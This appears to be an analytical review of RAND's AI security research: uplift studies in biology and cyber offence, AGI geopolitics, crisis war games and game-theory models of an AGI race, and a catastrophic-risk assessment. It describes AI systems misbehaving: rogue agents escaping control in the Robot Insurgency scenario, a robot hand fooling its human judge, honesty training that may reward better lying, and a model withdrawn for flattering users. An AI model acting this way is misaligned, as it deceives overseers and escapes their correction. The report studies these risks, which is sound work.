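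The researchers did no laboratory work and did not check whether the designed proteins would function. They wrote that the realistic questions measure the "marginal uplift" agents may provide in choosing tools. This is a different use of "uplift", because nobody tried to choose the tools without an agent, so the study measured what agents can do, not how much they add. Its more limited conclusion, that agents can manage the early stages and deserve closer testing, is well supported.

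RAND started this study itself and, unusually, named the donors who had supported it through the Audacious Project, including Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn.

### Which questions still separate models

Once every new model answers nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the average score stops showing whether models are improving. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find the questions that were still useful.

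Many large testing programmes use this method to design and score exams, as ETS's *Basic concepts of item response theory* (2020) explains. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, on a single scale. It also estimates each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A common version of the formula is

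P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which applies the method to AI, sets c at zero for open questions and at one divided by the number of options for multiple-choice questions.

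Suppose an older model has an ability of 0 and a newer one has an ability of 2. Here is how they would do on three invented open questions.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Badly written | 1 | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |

The hard question clearly shows which model is better, the badly written one helps very little, and the easy one doesn't help at all. If the hard question had four answer options, guessing would raise the older model's chance of getting it right from 12 to 34 percent and make the difference between the models less clear.

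If a benchmark combined nine easy questions with the hard one, the older model would average about 91 percent and the newer one about 99 percent. A reader might conclude that biology models had barely improved, even though the newer model could do something the older one almost always failed at.

Ellison and colleagues found a similar pattern in real benchmarks of biology that could be misused. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a set of harder ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risks. Old benchmark averages may therefore have hidden the progress that officials most needed to know about.

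The method can show that a question distinguishes between models, but deciding whether the question matters to an attacker requires a judgement about biology. The method also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, getting one question right doesn't affect the chance of getting another right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. If ten questions come from one scientific paper, for example, a model that has learned the paper may get all ten right, and the method will count this as ten separate pieces of evidence.

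SecureBio combines several benchmarks into one score, which has continued to rise with newer models. SecureBio notes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that some new models score lower than earlier ones because developers have trained or configured them to refuse risky questions. A lower score can therefore reflect better safeguards rather than less biological capability, and the difference matters if someone who steals a model could remove its safeguards.

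### The cyberattack trial

RAND returned to comparing people with and without AI when it studied cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to know how much chatbots help attackers who aren't experts. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 157 people into two groups between September 2025 and January 2026. One group could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

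The cyber study had more than four times as many participants as the main comparison in RAND's biology experiment. Its outcome was also easier to judge. Participants attacked deliberately vulnerable computer systems in "capture the flag" exercises, where finding a hidden item proves that an attack has worked, so nobody had to estimate whether a written plan would succeed.

The exercises formed three complete multi-stage attacks of increasing difficulty. In most comparisons, AI made no statistically significant difference to completion rates. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

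The novices gained mostly at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues think the models taught them some basics and perhaps encouraged them to continue, but helped less with the later stages. Among participants who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures are hard to interpret because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI kept some slower people from giving up, the figures would understate how much time it saved.

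Half of the people with access to AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40 percent had to follow up three or more times. The refusals slowed people down, so the same models without safeguards might have helped more.

RAND recommended that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. It also wanted researchers to focus on the bottlenecks where a little help could produce many more successful attacks. But an official who read only the main result could reasonably have concluded that AI wasn't yet much use to unskilled hackers.

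That conclusion was already out of date when RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, RAND published a second study of the same exercises, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each exercise in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. In the trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder exercises.

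The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process stalled. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what most participants in the trial couldn't. This is an inference, since no novices took part in the second study, but it is fairly safe because the researchers did so little themselves.

The later measurements used different models, and used them as agents rather than as chatbots assisting people. An agent tries something, reads the error and tries again, while a person with a chatbot has to copy each command across and describe what happened. Because both the models and the way of using them changed, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. It does show that the trial had measured the combined ability of people and chatbots, and that people were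 often the weaker part.

This also makes uplift harder to use as a measure in cybersecurity. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with and without a model, which makes sense to measure while people do most of the work. When an agent does nearly all of it, testing the agent alone is quicker and probably more accurate. Uplift still makes sense as a measure in biology, because someone has to do the laboratory work.

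Sperisen and colleagues noticed another problem when one model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. This is also a danger in real life, since a company might only partly clean up after an attack. It can also skew the test results, because a model that starts from another's work may look cheaper and faster than it is.

The exercises had no defenders. Real companies may detect an intruder and respond, and they can use AI too, so the agent's success doesn't mean it could break into a well-run network. Sperisen and colleagues think these exercises will soon be too easy to be useful, and want future tests to include people defending the network. Such tests would cost much more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

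## AGI strategy research and crisis exercises

RAND set up an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd argue that dismissing the possibility could leave the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

### Five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper that sorted the dangers of AGI into five national security problems. On 25 March Mitre took the list to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told the senators that:

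- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back
- it might change what makes a country powerful, and so shift the global balance of power
- it might act as a "malicious mentor" that talks people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons
- it might become an actor in its own right, beyond human control
- the pursuit of AGI might itself make the world unstable

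A country could be the first to develop a wonder weapon and still lose ground through a shift in power. Mitre cited military history research finding that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. AGI could shift the advantage between forces that hide and forces that look for them, or between a few precise weapons and many ordinary ones. The military that reorganised fastest would gain most, even if another country had made the breakthrough.

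Mitre conceded that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he thought AI agents might help non-experts by doing some of the work as well as explaining it. His account of AGI as an independent actor includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. He cited 2023 Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, on this point.

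Instability depends partly on what leaders believe. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive lead might strike first or build up its forces, even if it has misjudged the rival's progress. Allan Dafoe raised a similar concern in his 2018 research agenda. The list includes his concern and Bengio's alongside questions about the military balance that a defence committee discusses every year.

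Mitre opened by asking what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He did not answer the question in his written testimony. He suggested only that the Defense Department, which was starting on a new National Defense Strategy, use the five problems to check how well the strategy dealt with AGI.

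In a video RAND published with the testimony, Mitre was more specific. He wanted security officials to understand the technology, since companies rather than governments were developing it, and to experiment with it using enough computing power to find military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon. He also wanted plans ready for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead.

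These requests conflict because an American search for wonder weapons would give China a reason to hurry, which would worsen instability. In June 2025, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his talk by the research company NSI.

RAND's own security research provides another example of how solving one problem can worsen another. A developer that hides its work from foreign spies also leaves foreign governments unsure how far it has progressed. Similarly, strict limits on who may use a model would keep it from non-experts but slow its spread through the economy and the armed forces, which Mitre argues determines which countries gain power. Officials therefore can't address the five problems independently and have to decide which matters most, but the list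 doesn't rank them.

### Eight possible futures

In July 2025 RAND published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study of possible long-term outcomes. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drafted scenarios from existing writing on AI and geopolitics, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and then revised them. They chose outcomes for their impact rather than their likelihood, reasoning that a small chance of a catastrophe can still justify preparing for it.

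| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (a war) |

The most useful part is the list of assumptions behind each scenario. In the coalition scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, defences keep pace with new weapons, and the United States and its allies pull ahead by adopting AGI quickly and denying chips to their rivals. This scenario assumes that American companies earn enough from AI to keep investing and that allies in the chip supply chain go along with the chip controls.

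The leading country must also gain an advantage from being ahead. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would, because a country close behind might get most of the benefits. Finally, developers must be able to make AGI behave as people intend. If they can't, the same sequence of events leads to a much worse outcome.

The study presents the number of developers as crucial to the outcome. But its table has the same four outcomes in both rows, so a reader can't predict who will come out ahead from the number of developers alone. The researchers also acknowledge that cause runs both ways, since a government's decisions affect how many developers there are. The categories can be imprecise too. In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China end up with roughly equivalent AGI, which the researchers count as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its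 edge.

Pavel and colleagues warn that their interviewees were mostly AI experts, who may have overlooked causes outside their field. The eight scenarios have no probabilities attached, so planners can use them to notice when an assumption fails, but not to decide how to divide a budget among them.

### How a Day After exercise works

RAND also runs "Day After" exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The exercises follow a method that its researchers developed for earlier security problems, and RAND says its AGI centre has run hundreds of them. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. AGI could have very large effects that nobody can predict in detail, so they expect the government to make most of its policy in response to particular incidents, though it can still rehearse beforehand.

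An exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation from the players:

1. RAND brings together 10 to 16 people. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor opens a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security.
2. Each player takes an official's role and speaks for that official's department, but need not imitate the person who really holds the job.
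3. An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing says otherwise, politics and technology are much as they are today.
4. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should aim for, consider options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president.
5. The story moves forward, usually for the worse. After a second briefing the players make new recommendations and look back at their first ones.
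6. Some groups then work backwards and ask what the government could have done beforehand.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts later compare the notes from several runs to identify the judgements that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that they thought somebody should have written. The notetaker also records needs that the discussion only implied, so some of the results are RAND's interpretation of what the players said.

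### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Gifts, including some from Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for it.

In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

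The players' first decisions depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A wrong guess would be harmful because a government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation.

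Players in every run therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and cutting off data centres that might be infected.

After the second briefing, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for this kind of emergency. One group pointed out that the AI might already control the telephone and internet links they would use to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, and players disagreed. Some thought the scale of the threat might require it, while others feared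 that people would wreck systems the country would need for its recovery.

Players repeatedly found that they knew little about the country's options. They couldn't say which robots and control systems were in use, which were most exposed, or whether the government could order companies to switch them off. They used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors because, although they were security specialists, they had nothing better available. A better list may exist somewhere in government.

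### Two Moonshots and the economic games

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025) reports on six runs of a different scenario. In it, US intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

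The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge for itself what a model can do and whether the advantage from reaching AGI first would be lasting or brief. To speed up American companies, they often proposed investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to classified data.

Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended holding back Chinese progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried most about the safety of AGI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that the more a player believed in a first-mover advantage, the more seriously that player considered steps that could destabilise relations with China. The scenario contained no facts that could have settled the players' disagreement.

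In November 2026 RAND published its largest set of results, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), which drew on 26 games it ran between April 2025 and May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society faced either an economic crisis or a scenario about how businesses and civic groups would cope with AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm existing safety nets.

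The games extend RAND's AGI research well beyond security to a subject that was missing from the AI policy list Luke Muehlhauser published in 2023. Their main conclusion is that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace "every tool the government currently has to respond". This is a strong claim to base on games that RAND designed around severe disruption. The players' warnings show that people from very different organisations doubt the safety net could cope. Economists could test this by estimating how many people might lose their jobs, how quickly, and what unemployment insurance could pay.

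### What invited players can and cannot establish

The same caution applies to all these exercises. RAND's researchers gave the cyberattack in the Robot Insurgency no obvious culprit and then revealed that it was a rogue AI, so it isn't surprising that players found attribution important. The researchers also say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the danger as very large. The exercise can't be used to judge how likely such an attack is, since every player had to accept that it had happened.

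The exercises also can't show that a response would work. RAND writes both parts of the scenario in advance, so the players' first recommendations apparently don't affect what happens next. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, everyone played on the American side. Nobody played China's leaders, who might have refused the proposed cooperation or treated an American shutdown of networks as preparation for war.

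RAND invited three groups to play in its exercises: officials whose jobs involved AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI policy, and others whom its experts or earlier invitees recommended. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it leaves out most of those who think the subject is overblown.

Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All eleven players in the last run had worked in government, but only one of the twelve in the third had, and nine were junior analysts. A need that came up in all four runs is therefore more convincing than one that came up in a single run. Smith and colleagues usually distinguish between the two, but they don't say how many players in a run agreed.

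Exercises are better at finding gaps. If experienced officials ask for a plan and none of them has heard of one, they have found a gap in their own preparations, even if the scenario is artificial. This may be the main benefit for busy officials, who would probably not read about rogue AI for two hours but might take part in a two-hour discussion of it.

Smith and colleagues say that in later runs they may give players a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, to see how much it helps. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without it, as it did with the teams in its biology experiment, the comparison would provide evidence about how the capability affects decisions, but not about whether anyone could build it.

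### The race as a game

Mathematical models show exactly which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but they leave out most of what an official would know about the situation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised one such model, the prisoner's dilemma, at RAND in 1950. In it, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

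Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) applied the prisoner's dilemma to AGI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between steady development and acceleration, which means moving faster by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger of a catastrophe.

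The game is symmetrical, so one table gives either country's expected payoff:

| | Rival develops steadily | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country develops steadily** | (A + B) / 2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B) / 2 − c |

A country whose rival is developing steadily gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, and loses c because of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 points to the winner (A) and 20 to the other country (B), and that a steady country has a 20 percent chance (x) of beating one that accelerates. The gain is then 0.3 × 80, or 24 points, so the country is better off accelerating only if c is less than 24.

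| What the two countries do | Country's payoff if c is 10 | Country's payoff if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop steadily | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

If the cost is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether or not its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both went slowly. A promise to go slowly wouldn't hold, because a country could raise its payoff from 60 to 74 by breaking it.

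If the cost is 40, a country that breaks the promise drops from 60 to 44. Cooperation is now stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, since a country that slows down alone falls from 20 to −4. Cooperation therefore requires both governments to believe that the danger outweighs the prize and to expect each other to hold back.

In this model, a race remains a possible outcome however terrible the catastrophe, because one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full danger, and the other adds nothing to it by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those they would like to relax. In the example, the second country would do better to stay out if joining the race raised the danger by more than 24 points.

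The researchers then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and steady and accelerated development earn equal profits until then. Each country promises to develop steadily unless the other accelerates, in which case both will race from then on.

A country that cheats gains 24 points only if AGI arrives in that same round, so cheating is worth 2.4 points on average. Cheating also commits both countries to a race and to the full cost of the danger. Cooperation is therefore stable if that cost is above 2.4, compared with 24 in the one-round game. If the chance of AGI arriving in each round rises from 10 to 50 percent, the threshold rises to 12. An agreement would therefore be hardest to keep when AGI seemed closest, and harder still if acceleration also brought higher profits before AGI arrived.

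A country can deter cheating by threatening a race only if it can detect the cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on ways for the United States and China to verify each other's conduct, citing Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

The paper describes its model as "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but the result depends on the sizes of A and c, which the paper doesn't estimate. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone and someone who thinks it will resemble the internet can both accept the model and reach opposite conclusions. The model also assumes that the two governments see the same risks and rewards. The players in Two Moonshots did not, even though they were all in one room.

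Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026) reached a bleaker result. It also began with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then added wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and found that each made the competition worse. He found conditions for cooperation, specifically on non-proliferation, only when he included dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

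Repeated play helps cooperation in one RAND model and harms it in the other, so officials shouldn't treat either result as a general rule. In both models, a danger that both countries share can give them a reason to cooperate. Outside RAND, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this is true only if the harm from the danger is above the threshold and each government trusts that the other believes it is.

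### Whether the race itself is the danger

All these models assume that going faster is riskier. Sarah Kreps disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that the danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they may assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

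A quick and visible advance to AGI would shorten that period. Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars by forecasting how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might misread each other less often.

Miles Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners. He cites the leading developers' safety policies, which let them relax their safeguards if others do. He writes that companies now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He also mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users. His evidence is about companies competing for customers. Governments racing for military advantage might be more careful, though they would have more to lose by coming second.

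The two also disagree about timing. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is little reason to speed up. Kreps's timeline would give governments time to agree on the safety and security standards that Brundage wants.

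Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see rivals' test results and the scale of their training, but she admits that a country that discloses its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A race makes hiding more attractive, and a fast race in secret would combine the danger she fears with the one Brundage fears. Her case for speed is therefore weak unless openness comes first.

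James Fearon disputes the premise behind much of the racing, that AGI will let one nuclear power disarm another. He argues that nobody could test such a complicated attack in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems or move its weapons unpredictably. His argument counts against the most extreme version of Mitre's wonder weapon. Fearon is more worried that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, which is also on Mitre's list. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that a false belief can start a war as easily as a true one, because a leader who thinks a rival is about to gain a disarming strike may attack to prevent it.

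The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Inspectors can count missiles, but civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspecting one exposes the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to gain access to government customers. States' motives for joining are less clear, since they would be making their most valuable weapons identifiable to rivals.

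### Competing strategies

By 2026, RAND researchers were proposing their own strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on surviving whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. It would do this by making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) recommend that the president of the European Commission order a preparedness report, ideally within six months.

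*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile AI safety advocates and defence strategists. It argues that people need institutions and technology that let them live alongside AI without losing control of their own affairs, and that nobody can build these unless relations between the great powers are reasonably stable. On this argument, each group needs the other's work, but the paper does not settle what to do when a measure helps one aim and harms the other.

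RAND's latest recommendation is a strategy of "Freedom of Action", according to the September 2026 newsletter *Import AI 473* by Anthropic's Jack Clark (Clark, 2026). RAND argues that since nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go, the United States should spend money now to keep its choices open. It should invest in AI safety and in sharing the benefits of AI, build tools to monitor frontier AI and verify agreements, overhaul its security institutions, and write emergency plans. Players in the Day After exercises had asked for several of these measures.

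The strategy aims both to secure an American advantage and to ensure "humanity's survival with agency". Keeping options open is reasonable when the future is this uncertain, and much of the list would be useful in any of the eight scenarios. But the options include racing, and if the United States visibly stays ready to accelerate, China could think it is about to do so. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best by accelerating too.

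## AI in the catastrophic risk assessment ordered by Congress

RAND's assessment of catastrophic risk answered a question set by Congress, unlike its AGI research, for which RAND chose the questions. In 2022 Congress ordered the government to examine what could devastate civilisation or end humanity in the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked RAND to carry out the assessment. RAND announced the result on 31 October 2024 in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*. The assessment covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war.

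### The Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022. They were the two most senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee. Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Maggie Hassan later joined as sponsors. The bill itself died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), but Congress added a revised version to the annual defence act that December.

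The committee had wanted the president to set up a body with members from across the government, including NASA and the Federal Reserve. The final law gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They had to coordinate the assessment, then add a strategy for protecting civilians to each of the plans that federal agencies use to work together in a disaster. They also had to lead a national exercise to test the strategy and revise it afterwards.

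Congress defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without setting a minimum number of deaths. It defined existential risk more narrowly than the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped start academic research on the subject. Congress's definition covers only "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", while Bostrom's also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If an AI system took control of the world but kept people alive, that could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition but only a global one under the Act.

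The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), that people might abuse new technologies such as AI in ways that pose catastrophic risk, so its concern was misuse more than loss of control. The Act refers to the "use and development of emerging technologies", which RAND's researchers took to cover AI and synthetic biology. They dealt with synthetic biology under pandemics.

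Supporters of the bill based their case more on recent experience than on AI. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* that pandemics and climate change had already caught the government unprepared.

### How RAND did the assessment

FEMA and the DHS Science and Technology Directorate asked for help from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, the federally funded research and development center that RAND runs for DHS. The directorate paid for the study. Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan led the team that wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024).

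The center belongs to RAND's homeland security division, but a different division does most of RAND's AI security work. Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI. Edward Geist, who had co-written RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war, worked on the nuclear chapter. RAND's best-known AI security researchers were not on the team, though it thanked Jason Matheny for advice, and Jeff Alstott, Greg McKelvey and Sella Nevo for introductions to other scholars.

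The researchers reviewed existing studies and did no experiments. They searched for English-language articles published between January 2013 and September 2023, and added some later material. Their main database search found 88 articles on AI, 178 on asteroids and 16 on supervolcanoes. Despite the small number of articles on supervolcanoes, the team rated that evidence much more highly than the evidence on AI, because past eruptions left deposits that geologists can date.

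Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every hazard: what causes it, what it could do, how the danger might change in the next decade, how good the evidence is, and what people can do about it. They considered four kinds of harm:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude
- damage to ecosystems
- disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, meaning a loss of things such as health, relationships and control over one's surroundings

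Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. The team did not make this its main measure, because some of the hazards have no precedent and the evidence for the others comes from very different fields. A single ranking would have hidden those differences. The Act also required estimates only where they were feasible and credible.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next decade |
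|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Good on past eruptions, weaker on timing and global effects | Constant |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
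| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here for a problem where experts don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes. The researchers list AI risk as increasing but write that they can't determine the change with any confidence, so they seem surer of its direction than of its size.

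### AI as an amplifier

The team thought AI was fundamentally different from the other hazards because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". AI can do damage only through people, weapons or machines, unlike an asteroid, which destroys a city by hitting it. Willis and colleagues therefore treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". This can happen when someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, or when an AI system influences something important in a way people didn't intend.

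The researchers describe five weaknesses behind these dangers. AI may supply harmful information. Developers may give a system a goal that doesn't fully capture what they want, which the researchers call a specification failure. A system may fail in conditions its training data didn't cover. Attackers may corrupt that data or design inputs that mislead the system. People may fail to notice a system's errors or be unable to correct them.

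A 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and his colleagues illustrates the second weakness. They trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer judging whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to hover its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like success to the observer. Training a system to be honest can go wrong for the same reason. Trainers can punish only the lies they detect, so the training may reward better lying.

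The assessment then applies these weaknesses to particular catastrophes. For nuclear war, the researchers thought the least likely scenario was that a badly designed system in the chain of command would set off a weapon by itself. They thought AI was much more likely to mislead a person, for example by wrongly reporting an incoming attack. A leader might also strike first, believing that AI and better sensors had made it possible to destroy all of an enemy's weapons.

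The evidence on pandemics is weaker. The main example is a drug-discovery model that proposed possible chemical weapons after researchers changed it to reward toxicity. Chemicals don't spread from person to person, so the example is weak evidence about pandemics. The team also cites RAND's experiment on planning biological attacks, but only because a chatbot suggested a way to spread toxins and a cover story for obtaining a dangerous pathogen. The AI chapter leaves out the experiment's main result, which RAND had published nine months earlier, that there was no clear uplift. The team does warn that someone with the right information would still have to make the weapon.

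The assessment suggests that AI might damage the environment by clearing forests to increase farm output if nobody told it to value the forests. It puts the chance of AI contributing to a global environmental catastrophe at about the same as the chance of humans causing one, "which seems high as it is". It is unclear how this fits with the assessment's estimate of a less than 1 percent chance of warming above 4°C, though an environmental catastrophe could take other forms.

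AI could also disrupt markets, elections and power grids. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in new software, and AI could make similar mistakes faster and on a larger scale. Willis and colleagues argue that whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the affected systems were than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

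### Loss of control

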